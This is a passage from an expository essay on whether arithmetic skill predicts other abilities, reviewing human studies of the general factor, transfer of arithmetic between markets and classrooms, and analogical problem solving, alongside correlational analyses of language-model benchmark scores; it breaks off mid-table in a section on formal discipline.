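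Age can also make these links look stronger than they are. In *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, Hickendorff (2021) gave 444 Dutch pupils in grades three to six 48 arithmetic problems, along with tests of working memory, reading and reasoning (Raven's matrices, in which pupils pick the piece that completes a pattern). All the correlations were substantial, but they pool four grades, and sixth-graders do better than third-graders at nearly everything. The average score on ordinary one-step word problems rose from 22% in third grade to 76% in sixth.

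Hickendorff prints the averages and spreads for each grade, which is enough to estimate the correlations among pupils in the same grade:

| Correlation of one-step word problems with | All four grades together | Within a grade (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-verbal reasoning | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Working memory | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.56 | 0.28 |

Each correlation shrinks by between a third and a half, and the one for working memory ends up close to Ji and Guo's. The same problem is much worse with AI models, because newer models are better at nearly everything than models from a few years earlier.

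Scores on plain sums correlated with reasoning, memory and reading about as strongly as scores on one-step word problems did. For pupils of this age, putting a simple sum into a story seems to add little to what the score reveals about them.

Hickendorff also added an irrelevant number to some problems, such as how many countries the contestants in a cycling race came from. The pupils' scores fell by only three or four points, a difference too small to rule out chance. Even the strongest model that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested had a far larger drop on problems like the kiwi one, though those distractions were probably harder to ignore.

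### A general factor and its rival explanations

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively. Someone with a large vocabulary tends to have a good memory and to be good at puzzles. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, contributes to performance on all of them. Psychologists now use "general factor" for a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in scores on many tests. In people it usually accounts for 40–50% of the variation.

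Mathematics is one of the better indicators of this factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, cite several studies in which arithmetic was more strongly related to the factor than any other test in the battery. A person's mathematics score is therefore a reasonable but far from perfect guide to how they will do on other mental tests.

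Whether the factor corresponds to anything in the mind is a separate matter. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes a statistical *g*, which merely summarises the correlations, from a psychological *g*, a real capacity that causes them. The statistical version is well established. Factors that researchers extract from quite different test batteries correlate above 0.95, and they predict education, job performance and health. The psychological version has several rivals:

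- **A single cause:** people differ in something basic, such as the speed of mental processing, that affects every test.
- **Sampling:** each test draws on many small processes, and any two tests happen to share some of them.
- **Mutualism:** abilities help one another to grow, as when a child who reads well learns more mathematics from the textbook.
- **Process overlap:** different tests make demands on the same few processes, such as controlling attention.

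Godfrey Thomson proposed the sampling explanation in 1916. For example, suppose a mind contains 100 independent processes of equal importance, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 processes, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Psychologists typically find correlations of 0.45–0.50 between real tests, so the example produces a similar pattern without any general ability.

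A mathematics score can predict other scores under all four explanations, but the effects of raising it would differ. If a single cause lies behind every test, extra mathematics lessons might improve only the mathematics. Under mutualism, they should eventually help with other things too. Researchers can't choose between the explanations from correlations alone, so they have to teach people mathematics and see what else improves.

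### Children whose arithmetic and general ability diverge

A correlation of 0.5 leaves room for many exceptions. Psychologists use the term "mathematical learning disability" for children who are poor at arithmetic despite having at least average intelligence. In *The Contributions of Domain-General and Numerical Factors to Third-Grade Arithmetic Skills*, Cowan and Powell (2013) cite a survey of 9- and 10-year-olds in which 66% of the children with poor arithmetic scored in the bottom quarter on a Raven reasoning test, while the other 34% scored higher.

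Cowan and Powell tested 258 third-graders in England on arithmetic, on general abilities such as working memory and language, and on skills specific to numbers. These number skills included understanding the number system and estimating where a number belongs on a line, and both helped explain differences in arithmetic that general abilities did not. Most children with arithmetic difficulties had both general and number-specific weaknesses, but the only weakness shared by all those with lasting difficulties was in handling multi-digit numbers. Poor arithmetic can therefore reflect a much narrower weakness than poor reasoning.

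Guimaraes and Mervis studied 72 nine-year-olds with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition that usually causes mild intellectual disability. On average, the children were clearly better at reading than at mathematics. Yet within the group, working memory and non-verbal reasoning predicted mathematics much as they do in other children. A group can therefore have an unusual profile of strengths even when the same abilities correlate within it. This means we can't use a correlation from one group to infer what level of reading goes with a given level of mathematics in another.

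### Reducing many scores to one

Researchers who study AI models often look for a general factor with principal component analysis. With two tests, each model can be plotted as a dot on a chart, with its mathematics score on the horizontal axis and its reading score on the vertical axis. If the two scores correlate, the dots form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the line that runs along the length of the cloud, and a model's position on this line is the single number that best preserves the differences between models. Each additional test adds a dimension to the chart, but the method is the same.

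Analysts report how much of the total variation the first component captures, but this percentage means little without the number of tests. If *k* tests are on the same scale and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Four tests that all correlate at 0.9 give 92.5%, four uncorrelated tests give 25%, and two uncorrelated tests give 50%.

Ilić and Gignac used a related method, factor analysis, to try to separate what tests share from what is specific to each. Their data were test results for 3,862 models, which the website Hugging Face published in March 2024. Many of the models were slight variations on one another, so the team removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They chose 12 tests of mathematics, reading, knowledge and common sense.

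Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, well above the 40–50% usual in people. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath it but found only one, a mixture of reading and knowledge. A set of questions on algebra, statistics and econometrics had the strongest link to the general factor. These are some of the correlations with GSM8K:

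| Test | Correlation with GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Algebra, statistics and econometrics | 0.80 |
| Health and medicine | 0.75 |
| Law, ethics and philosophy | 0.73 |
| European history | 0.68 |
| Elementary mathematics, multiple choice | 0.62 |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene | 0.58 |

Oddly, GSM8K predicted scores on health and medicine better than scores on another test of elementary mathematics. The other test had only 51 questions and was less reliable, and correcting for measurement error would raise its correlation with GSM8K to about 0.72. Even with that correction, GSM8K predicted medical scores about as well as it predicted scores on the other mathematics test. People have to study medicine and mathematics separately, but a language model learns both from the same text, so a model that has learned more from that text is likely to know more about both.

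The tests probably made the factor look stronger than it is. All 12 used written text, and none tested fluid reasoning well. Most were also long and reliable. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still higher than in people. The models were weak by later standards. They averaged 18% on GSM8K, and half scored below 9%, so the results describe a time when GSM8K scores still varied widely between models.

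Ilić and Gignac call the factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it represents intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise that comes from training, although Krakauer reports that they concluded in favour of achievement. Correlations could hardly settle the question, because a model with more training would do better on many tests in either case.

Model size is another possible explanation. Among the 577 models with usable figures, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is often just a proxy for size. People have no equivalent of a parameter count, so psychologists' methods don't account for one. Kearns's alternative lets size influence several separate abilities, which then influence the scores, and allows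 for measurement error. It fitted results from a public leaderboard better than an ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared.

If a mathematics score mostly reflects a model's size, it can still predict the model's score in history, but calling it a measure of mathematical reasoning is misleading, which is a problem of construct validity. Size can't be the whole explanation, because a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation, and models of the same size differ in the amount and quality of their training text.

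*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) recommends dropping the search for an underlying intelligence and calling a model general if its measured performance is reliably good across a wide range of tasks, whatever the reason. That is a sensible rule for someone choosing a model, but under it a mathematics score counts no more than a score on any other task, since the only way to establish breadth is to test many other things.

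### Scores that rise together over time

Two abilities can correlate almost perfectly just because both improve from year to year. Suppose a company releases four models at equal intervals, with these scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Steady rise | Mathematics minus rise | Reading minus rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 19 | 20 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 39 | 43 | 40 | −1 | +3 |
| 3 | 59 | 57 | 60 | −1 | −3 |
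| 4 | 81 | 81 | 80 | +1 | +1 |

The correlation between the mathematics and reading scores is 0.99, but only because later models are better at both. The two sets of scores follow a steady rise of 20 points per model, and the last two columns contain what is left after subtracting that rise. Multiplying these columns row by row gives −1, −3, +3 and +1, which add up to zero, so the remainders are uncorrelated. A model that is unusually good at mathematics for its date is therefore no more likely than any other to be unusually good at reading.

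Real data need the same check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared 17 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects. It used rank correlations, which compare the order of the models rather than their exact scores. Epoch AI found a median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (A note on its method gives these two figures the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

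If one model outscores another on one benchmark, it also does so on a second benchmark about 80% of the time when the two benchmarks are in the same category, and about 75% of the time when they are not. So a mathematics score predicts a coding score almost as well as it predicts another mathematics score. But Epoch AI warns that these correlations depend heavily on the range of the models' release dates. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 would outscore GPT-2 XL on almost any test. Some pairs of benchmarks also have as few as five models in common.

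Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had scores on all five of his main benchmarks: GSM8K, competition mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). The first principal component captured 90% of the variation in scores. To remove the effect of time, he estimated the steady rise in scores on each benchmark and subtracted it, as in the example above. The first component still captured 77%, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks remained positive, averaging 0.71.

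Unlike the imaginary models, real models that are good at mathematics for their date also tend to be good at other things for their date. This is the best evidence that mathematics scores predict rankings in other areas, though it comes from only 19 models.

GSM8K scores predict performance in some subjects much better than in others. After Krakauer removed the rise over time, GSM8K correlated at 0.90 with programming but only 0.47 with graduate-level science, the lowest of the ten. Competition mathematics correlated at 0.86 with the same science test. With 19 models, the true value of the 0.47 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from just above 0 to about 0.75. School mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to which of two models released at about the same time is better at difficult science.

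### A weakening factor

Krakauer also argues that the general factor rose and then fell. He divided the models by release date and analysed each group separately on four benchmarks, leaving out the science test:

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
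| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

His explanation is that in 2023 every company was doing much the same thing, training ever larger models on ever more text, so the models differed mainly in their size and the amount of text they were trained on. The companies then began to specialise. Some trained models to reason at length before answering, while others concentrated on code or on using tools such as search engines. If he is right, a mathematics score now predicts a model's other abilities less well than it used to.

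The 64% figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. If four models take four unrelated tests, the first component will capture about 60% of the variation on average, simply because there are so few models. Krakauer acknowledges that this group is too small for a statistical test. The fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, but with seven or eight models in each group, a correlation could easily drop from 0.90 to 0.73 by chance.

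Saturation could produce a similar fall in the correlations without any specialisation. By late 2024, the remaining differences between leading models' scores on GSM8K were largely due to luck and faulty questions. Luck on one test doesn't predict luck on another, so the correlations would shrink even if one ability still underlay all the scores. Harder benchmarks would help distinguish the two explanations.

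Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the five benchmark scores. Seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he takes to mean that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself makes such a result almost inevitable. Each model's five remaining scores add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its general level on one test must be below it on others. With five tests, this makes the average correlation about −0.25 whether or not models gain one skill at the expense of another.

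After the subtraction, competition mathematics was correlated with graduate-level science (0.59) and GSM8K with programming (0.53), while GSM8K and science were strongly negatively correlated (−0.80). School mathematics seems to belong with carrying out a procedure correctly, and competition mathematics with difficult science, so treating "mathematics" as a single ability hides this difference.

### One ability or many

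Epoch AI relies on the correlations between benchmarks to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI works out their relative difficulty from the models that took more than one. A model scores higher for doing well on harder benchmarks, so the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they took no tests in common. The index also has separate versions for mathematics and software engineering, which are useful only if a model's standing in those fields can differ from its general standing.

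Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for why one number summarizes a model's performance across many tasks so well. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work to improve, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

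Benchmark scores would look much the same whether skill at mathematics carried over to other subjects or developers improved their models at each subject separately. A company with ten times as much money as its rival can buy better training data for mathematics, law and programming. Its models will then lead in all three, even if the mathematics data does nothing for the law score. Looking at more benchmarks of the usual kind wouldn't reveal this, because developers work on those as well.

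If the link between mathematics and other subjects is deep, a sudden jump in a model's mathematics score is good evidence that it has also improved in subjects nobody has tested yet. If the link is contingent on what developers choose to work on, the jump is evidence only that the developer has worked on mathematics, and anyone who wants to know about law has to find out whether the developer worked on that too.

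The history of AI has examples of both narrow and general skill. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks, without anyone having to build a separate program for each.

Epoch AI found that the first principal component of its own benchmark data captured about half the variation, with positive weights on its main benchmarks. A second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps, but relatively poor at interpreting images and at very hard mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this had not made its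 models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Epoch AI treats this as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. It also notes that developers spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one ability determined performance in all of them. But this spending isn't decisive either, because each piece of specialised training could still bring a good deal of general benefit.

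A better test would use a benchmark of some unusual skill that no developer has worked on. If the models' ranking on it matched their general ranking, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also get more attention, which could make unusual skills seem less related to general ability than they are.

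Golsefid's impossible premises come close to such a test, since the model that was weakest at school mathematics detected the most of them. The comparison covers only four models, so it shows that the two rankings can disagree but not how often they do. Training a model on mathematics alone would be a more direct test.

### From people to machines

A child who is very good at mathematics will probably also have a good working memory, but it would be a mistake to conclude the same about a language model. The correlation describes how children differ from one another, given that they have similar brains and spend a similar number of years at school. Models differ in other ways, such as size, training data and their developers' aims, so the correlation may not hold among them.

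A general factor in models doesn't close this gap, because two populations can each have one and still find quite different things hard. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. They then gave ten recent models three tests that psychologists use on people, and compared the results with those of 9 to 11 volunteers and some published human scores.

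On puzzles like Raven's matrices, people solved 81% of the versions with pictures but only about 44% of those with letters and symbols. The models did better with text than with pictures. In another test, the solver had to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening a box already known to be empty. People made few mistakes, and almost none when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the record, but several still scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures because they couldn't use the information they had.

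The human sample was very small, but the contrast is large. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on a version of the box test with pictures, and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. No one would have expected this from the human correlations between mathematics and working memory.

Correlations among models are a better basis for predictions about a new model if its developers built it much like the others. They become unreliable when a developer focuses on the test used for the prediction. If a company trains a model on huge numbers of school mathematics problems, its GSM8K score may rise far above what its other abilities would suggest. Someone using the correlations from 2024 would then predict that the model is good at medicine too, and could be quite wrong.

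## Whether arithmetic skill carries over to a new setting

A correlation describes how people rank on two tests, but not whether someone who can do a calculation in one setting can also do it in another. Researchers have repeatedly found people who calculate almost without error at work but get similar sums wrong on paper. This failure to transfer is surprising in elementary arithmetic, because four coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each cost 140 cruzeiros whether a customer or a teacher asks.

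### Coconuts in Recife

Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann (1985), in *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools*, tested five children aged 9 to 15 who sold goods on the streets of Recife, Brazil. Interviewers posed as customers and asked 63 questions about real or possible purchases. Within a week, the same interviewers gave the children a school-style test with pencil and paper, based on problems each child had already solved on the street. The children answered 98% of the street questions correctly, but only 74% of the word problems and 37% of the calculations presented without a story.

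One 12-year-old found the price of four coconuts by starting from the price of three, which was 105. The child added 30 to get 135, then the remaining 5 to get 140. On the test, the same child multiplied 35 by 4 on paper. The child multiplied 4 × 5 to get 20 and carried the 2, but added it to the 3 before multiplying instead of afterwards. This gave 5 × 4 = 20 and a final answer of 200. Carraher and colleagues saw no sign that the children checked whether such answers made sense for the problem.

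Another child had to give change from 500 cruzeiros for two coconuts at 40 each, and counted up from the price: "80, 90, 100, 420". On the test, this child wrote down 420 + 80 and got 130. When the interviewer asked how, the child started counting in hundreds, noticed the mistake and said 500. The child could do the sum, but the written routine led to the wrong answer.

The evidence is thin, since there were only five children. The difference between the street questions and the bare sums was statistically significant, but the difference between the street questions and the word problems was not.

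Adults show a similar pattern. Lave (1985), in *Introduction: Situationally Specific Practice*, gathers results from several workplaces and shops. California shoppers got 98% of their calculations right when comparing products for value, but averaged 59% on a school-like test. Workers assembling orders at a Baltimore dairy made no errors while a researcher watched, but averaged 64% on their test. Lave also retells how the teacher James Herndon discovered that one of his weakest pupils had a paid job keeping score for a bowling team. When Herndon set the class problems about bowling scores, the pupil couldn't solve them.

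Part of the shoppers' success probably comes from choosing their own problems. Lave notes that they had usually narrowed the choice to two items before calculating. A shopper who finds a comparison too awkward can buy the usual brand, whereas every question on a test counts. But choosing problems can't explain the results from Recife, where the customers asked the questions.

### Undercover shoppers in India

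Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) studied the same question on a much larger scale in *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*. They surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 pupils from nearby schools who had no experience of selling.

Researchers dressed as ordinary customers bought two goods from each working child. In one transaction, a customer might ask for 800 g of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kg of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, and then pay with a 200-rupee note. The child has to do four calculations:

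1. The potatoes: 0.8 × 20 = 16 rupees.
2. The onions: 1.4 × 15 = 21 rupees.
3. The total: 16 + 21 = 37 rupees.
4. The change: 200 − 37 = 163 rupees.

Researchers posing as customers bought goods from 201 children in Kolkata, and asked again if a child got the total wrong. By the second try, 95–98% of the children had each transaction right, and most worked entirely in their heads. The researchers then revealed who they were and gave the children a standard Indian test of school arithmetic. Only 54% could do two written subtractions such as 46 − 29, and 32% could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number. Nearly all had reached the grade in which schools teach subtraction.

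The team repeated the study with 400 working children in Delhi and tested 200 pupils in the eighth and ninth grades there. The pupils acted as shopkeepers in a pretend market in their classroom, with plastic goods and toy money. They could use pen and paper and had no time limit.

| Task | Working children, Delhi | School pupils, Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Three market transactions (real or pretend) | 96%, 99%, 97% | 63%, 51%, 69% |
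| Five hypothetical sales, average | 76% | 96% |
| Written subtraction | 51% | 76% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |

Each group did badly at the task the other group found easier. Banerjee and colleagues tested several explanations for this that don't involve transfer.

Traders might know by heart what a kilogram of potatoes costs, so the customers avoided common amounts such as 500 g. The hypothetical sales tested this further by changing the prices and goods. In Delhi, 96% of the working children could price their own goods at the usual price, and 88% could do so at a new price. The share who answered correctly fell to 69% when the problem added a second, unfamiliar item, and to 61% with two unfamiliar items and a different way of pricing, such as by the piece instead of by weight. So the children weren't reciting prices, but their accuracy fell as the problems became less like their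 usual sales, even though all the problems were about markets.

Help from adults doesn't explain the results either. In Delhi, one child used a calculator, 2% got help from someone at the stall, and none wrote anything down. To test whether the children tried harder when money was at stake, the team paid a random half of them 10 rupees for each correct answer in the survey. This half did no better than the children who got a fixed payment. Reading was not the main obstacle, because spoken division problems were just as hard. In Kolkata 3% of the children solved them, and in Delhi 11% did.

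The children might also have panicked when the questions began to resemble school. In a later experiment, the researchers gave some children market problems first and praised others' mental arithmetic. Starting with market problems reduced the stress children reported, but neither treatment improved their subtraction.

Banerjee and colleagues think the working children did badly on school problems because they switched to school methods they had never mastered. The children's choice of method supports this. Only 4% used pen and paper to price their own goods, but 41% did to price two unfamiliar goods, and 58% did for arithmetic problems with no context. In the market, many used a shortcut such as 11 × 43 = (10 × 43) + 43. On school-like problems, the children scored 67% when the numbers suited this shortcut and 64% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

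### How much of the gap comes from the setting

The contrast between 96% and 15% exaggerates the effect of the setting, because the two tasks also differ in other ways. Selling vegetables requires a lot of multiplication but hardly any long division. In Delhi, the researchers also accepted rounded prices, since traders often round, whereas a written division has to be exact. If the exact price was 35.5 rupees, then 30, 35, 36 and 40 also counted as correct.

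Neither difference explains everything. The rounding rule didn't apply in Kolkata, where the children did just as well. Giving change is a subtraction, yet nearly half the children could not do the written subtractions. But someone who counts up from 37 to 200, as the child in Recife counted up from 80, gets the right change using a different skill from the subtraction taught in school.

An experiment in Delhi isolated the effect of context. It gave children spoken addition and multiplication problems with the same numbers, randomly assigned to come with a concrete story or without one. Working children solved 72% of the problems with a story and 64% of those without, while school pupils solved 73% and 78%. These effects are real but modest, so most of the much larger gaps must come from the choice of operation, the number of steps and the method the child used.

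The pupils' results also need careful interpretation. They solved 96% of the hypothetical sales problems with pen and paper, so their school arithmetic transferred quite well to problems about shopping. They had more trouble when they acted as shopkeepers, but Banerjee and colleagues concede that the game may have distracted or excited them.

Pupils also relied heavily on paper, each writing down an average of 102 numbers and 22 operations during the written exercises. Some worked out 24 × 8 by adding eight 24s, and others drew tally marks and counted them. Banerjee told MIT News, in *Study in India shows kids use different math skills at work*, that such pupils "learned an algorithm but didn't understand it". The scrap paper suggests a slightly different problem, since a pupil who adds eight 24s understands what multiplication means but lacks a quick way to do it.

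In the last of the studies, the researchers gave both groups a word problem that was meant to feel familiar to everyone, and didn't let them use paper. Vishal goes to the market with 200 rupees and buys 450 g of peas at 100 rupees a kilogram and 200 g of tomatoes at 90 rupees a kilogram. How much money does he have left? The peas cost 45 rupees and the tomatoes 18, so he has 137 left. On the first attempt, 36% of the working children and 1% of the pupils solved it. Because the ban on paper removed the pupils' usual method but not the working children's, this large gap reflects skill at mental arithmetic as much as familiarity with markets.

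Nobody assigned the children to markets or schools at random. The working children had on average completed about one grade less than the pupils in Delhi, and families who send a child to work differ from other families in many ways. The samples also weren't representative, since child labour is illegal in India and there is no list of markets that employ children. These problems affect comparisons between the two groups, but they matter much less for the main finding that the same child can sell vegetables without mistakes and fail at written arithmetic.

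*Candy Selling and Math Learning* (Saxe, 1988) found more overlap between school and street mathematics than other research had. Brazilian candy sellers used their street methods on school problems, and those who had been to school also used limited parts of school mathematics in their selling. Arithmetic skill can therefore carry over to a new setting, but it doesn't always.

### A fortress and a tumour

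In the markets, years of practice and differences in schooling make it hard to say exactly what fails to carry over. In laboratory studies, researchers give people the solution to one problem and watch whether they use it on another. Gick and Holyoak reported the best-known of these studies in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), using a puzzle that involves no arithmetic.

In one puzzle, a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. Few people think of this without help, and in one experiment 8% of 50 students did.

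Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined, and a large force would set off the mines. He divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads so that they arrive together. The two problems correspond almost point by point:

| Fortress | Tumour |
|---|---|
| The general's army | The rays |
| The mined roads prevent a full attack | The healthy tissue prevents a strong ray |
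| Small groups can pass safely | Weak rays can pass safely |
| The groups converge on the fortress | The rays converge on the tumour |

When the researchers told students that the story might give them a hint, and let them look back at it, 76% found the solution. In a later experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a memory test, and then tried the tumour problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it. Of the 15 who were given no hint, only 3 did, and 2 of those gave incomplete solutions and had not thought of using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well. The students without the hint had the solution in memory and could have applied it, but they didn't think to use it.

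These groups were small, but later experiments found the same effect. According to Pedone (2001), typical solution rates in the experiments that Gick and Holyoak published in 1980 and 1983 were about 10% with no story, 30% with a story and 80% with both a story and a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that the hint helped significantly.

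People miss the connection because a problem usually reminds them of things with the same subject matter. A tumour brings to mind hospitals and other illnesses, and nothing in the problem mentions soldiers. The two problems share relations, such as a force that has to be strong at the target and weak on the way, but a reader who hasn't yet solved the tumour problem may not see those relations clearly enough to search for them. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in subjects such as statistics and programming often borrow from earlier examples in the same subject, but that such borrowing is much rarer when the two problems come from different fields and look different.

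People are more likely to apply a solution when the problems match more closely, even when they are given a hint. Gick and Holyoak wrote a version of the story in which the general divides his army in the same way, but to put on a parade that the whole country can see, a reason unlike the doctor's. Only 49% of students who read this version solved the tumour problem, compared with 76% for the original story. In the 1983 experiments, people were also more likely to use a solution after comparing two stories that shared it than after reading only one, probably because the comparison drew attention to what the stories had in common.

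In India, Banerjee and colleagues suggested to some working children that they imagine an abstract sum as a sale, and to others that they use rounding, but neither hint made a measurable difference. Some pupils who got the problem about Vishal wrong received advice on how to break it down, and they did no better than pupils who just had a second try. An American student who fails the tumour problem may only need a reminder, but the Indian children seem to have lacked a method that worked in the new format.

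### From algebra to physics

Transfer can also be much easier in one direction than the other. Miriam Bassok and Keith Holyoak showed this in 1989 with two school topics that use the same mathematics. In algebra, an arithmetic progression is a series that grows by a fixed amount at each step. Its *n*th term is *a* + (*n* − 1)*d*, where *a* is the first term and *d* is the amount added. In physics, an object with constant acceleration gains a fixed amount of speed each second, so its speed after *t* seconds is *v* + *at*, where *v* is the starting speed and *a* is now the acceleration.

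For example, if the first row of a theatre has 15 seats and each row has 2 more than the one before, the tenth row has 15 + 9 × 2 = 33 seats. If a cart moves at 15 metres per second and gains 2 metres per second every second, its speed after 9 seconds is 15 + 9 × 2 = 33 metres per second.

Students who had learned about progressions usually recognised that they could solve the physics problems in the same way, but students who had learned the physics almost never applied it to the algebra problems. This is probably because the algebra students had practised on problems about many different things, and had learned that the subject of a problem didn't affect how to solve it. The physics students had learned equations about speed and acceleration, which don't appear in an algebra problem about a row of theatre seats.

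An abstract method won't be of much use in a new setting to someone who can barely carry it out. Bassok and Holyoak's students had learned their algebra well, but many of the Indian pupils had not mastered long division even as a written exercise. The case for abstract teaching is therefore weaker than the algebra result might suggest, although one of the Indian results also supports it: pupils did better on written problems about shopping than sellers did on school arithmetic.

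### Learning the second skill faster

Some psychologists think all these tests are too strict because people must solve a new problem alone, with nothing to consult, and only immediate success counts. John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued in 1999 that this approach misses the main benefit of earlier learning, which is that it helps people learn new things. A child who is an experienced seller might fail a written division problem today but learn to do it in a week, while a child without that experience would need a month. To detect this difference, researchers would have to teach both children and compare their progress.

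The argument is sound, and a single unaided test isn't enough to rebut it. But the Indian children had been in school for years, so any such benefit had plenty of time to appear. In Kolkata, 32% of the working children could do the written division, close to the 29% of fifth-graders in rural parts of the state. In Delhi, 15% of the working children could do it, compared with 18% in an earlier survey of the city. These comparisons are rough because the groups differ in age and background, but they show no obvious advantage for the working children.

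Banerjee and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in Delhi that comes closer to what Bransford and Schwartz wanted. Preschool children played mathematical games that produced a lasting improvement in their intuitive sense of number, but when they began formal arithmetic in first grade, they did no better than other children. In two later trials, children alternated between intuitive games and abstract symbols, and got better at both. The schools in the first experiment may have failed to build on what the children knew. If so, earlier skill can help with later learning, but only when teaching connects the new material to that skill.

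### Predicting one format from another

In the Delhi study, 96% of the children got the first market transaction right, and 15% could do the written division. Even if every child who could divide also got the transaction right, only 15.6% (0.15 ÷ 0.96) of those who got the transaction right could divide. Knowing that a child succeeded in the market therefore raises our estimate of the chance that the child can divide by less than one percentage point, because nearly every child succeeded there.

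Harder tasks separate the children, which could make them more informative, though an advantage in one format did not carry over to the other. Among the working children, those still at school were almost twice as good at abstract problems as those who had left, but no better at the problem about Vishal.

Failure in one setting is just as unreliable a guide to ability in another. A teacher who saw only the written tests would conclude that most of these children could not cope with four operations in a row, even though they do this for customers all day. Even among people, then, success at elementary arithmetic in one format is weak evidence of success in another. The safest way to find out whether someone can do arithmetic in a particular setting is to test them there.

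## Whether learning mathematics improves reasoning in general

People have believed for more than two thousand years that mathematics lessons improve reasoning about other subjects, which might seem unlikely given that arithmetic learned in a market often fails in a classroom. Plato wrote that even dull people who train in arithmetic "become much quicker than they would otherwise have been". John Locke wanted everyone with enough time to learn mathematics, "not so much to make them mathematicians as to make them reasonable creatures". Psychologists call this belief the theory of formal discipline. According to the theory, studying mathematics develops a general ability to reason, which people can use on any subject.

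The theory still influences policy. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, quote the claim from a 2004 report to the British government that mathematics education "disciplines the mind". They also note that British workers who studied mathematics after 16 earn 7–10% more at age 33 than others of similar ability and qualifications. But employers may be paying for the mathematics itself rather than for better reasoning.

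Psychologists began to attack the theory early in the history of their subject. In *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, Nisbett recounts how William James ridiculed the idea that arithmetic or Latin could exercise the mind like a muscle. Edward Thorndike tested the theory in a study published in 1924, which Attridge and Inglis summarise. He measured how pupils' intelligence test scores changed over a year in which they took various combinations of school subjects. French, chemistry and trigonometry were associated with small improvements, while the improvements associated with arithmetic, geometry and algebra were barely above zero.

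Thorndike's result is hard to reconcile with Plato's claim about arithmetic. But all of Thorndike's pupils were at school, so he could compare subjects only with one another, not with having no lessons. An intelligence test could also miss an improvement in one kind of reasoning.

### Four conclusions from one rule

Attridge and Inglis tested whether studying mathematics improves reasoning about "if". Pupils in England can give up mathematics at 16, and those who stay in education usually take three or four subjects at A-level, a two-year course. The researchers recruited 77 pupils who had chosen mathematics and 47 who had chosen English literature but not mathematics. They tested the pupils near the start of the first year and again at the end, when 44 mathematics and 38 literature pupils took part.

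The main test had 32 questions about imaginary cards. Each gave a rule, such as "if a card has a T, it also has a 7", and one more fact. The pupils had to say whether a certain conclusion followed. The test had eight questions on each of the four conclusions that people commonly draw. The last column of the table gives the change, in standard deviations, in how often the mathematics pupils accepted each conclusion.

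| Inference | Fact | Conclusion | Does it follow in logic? | People who usually accept it | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
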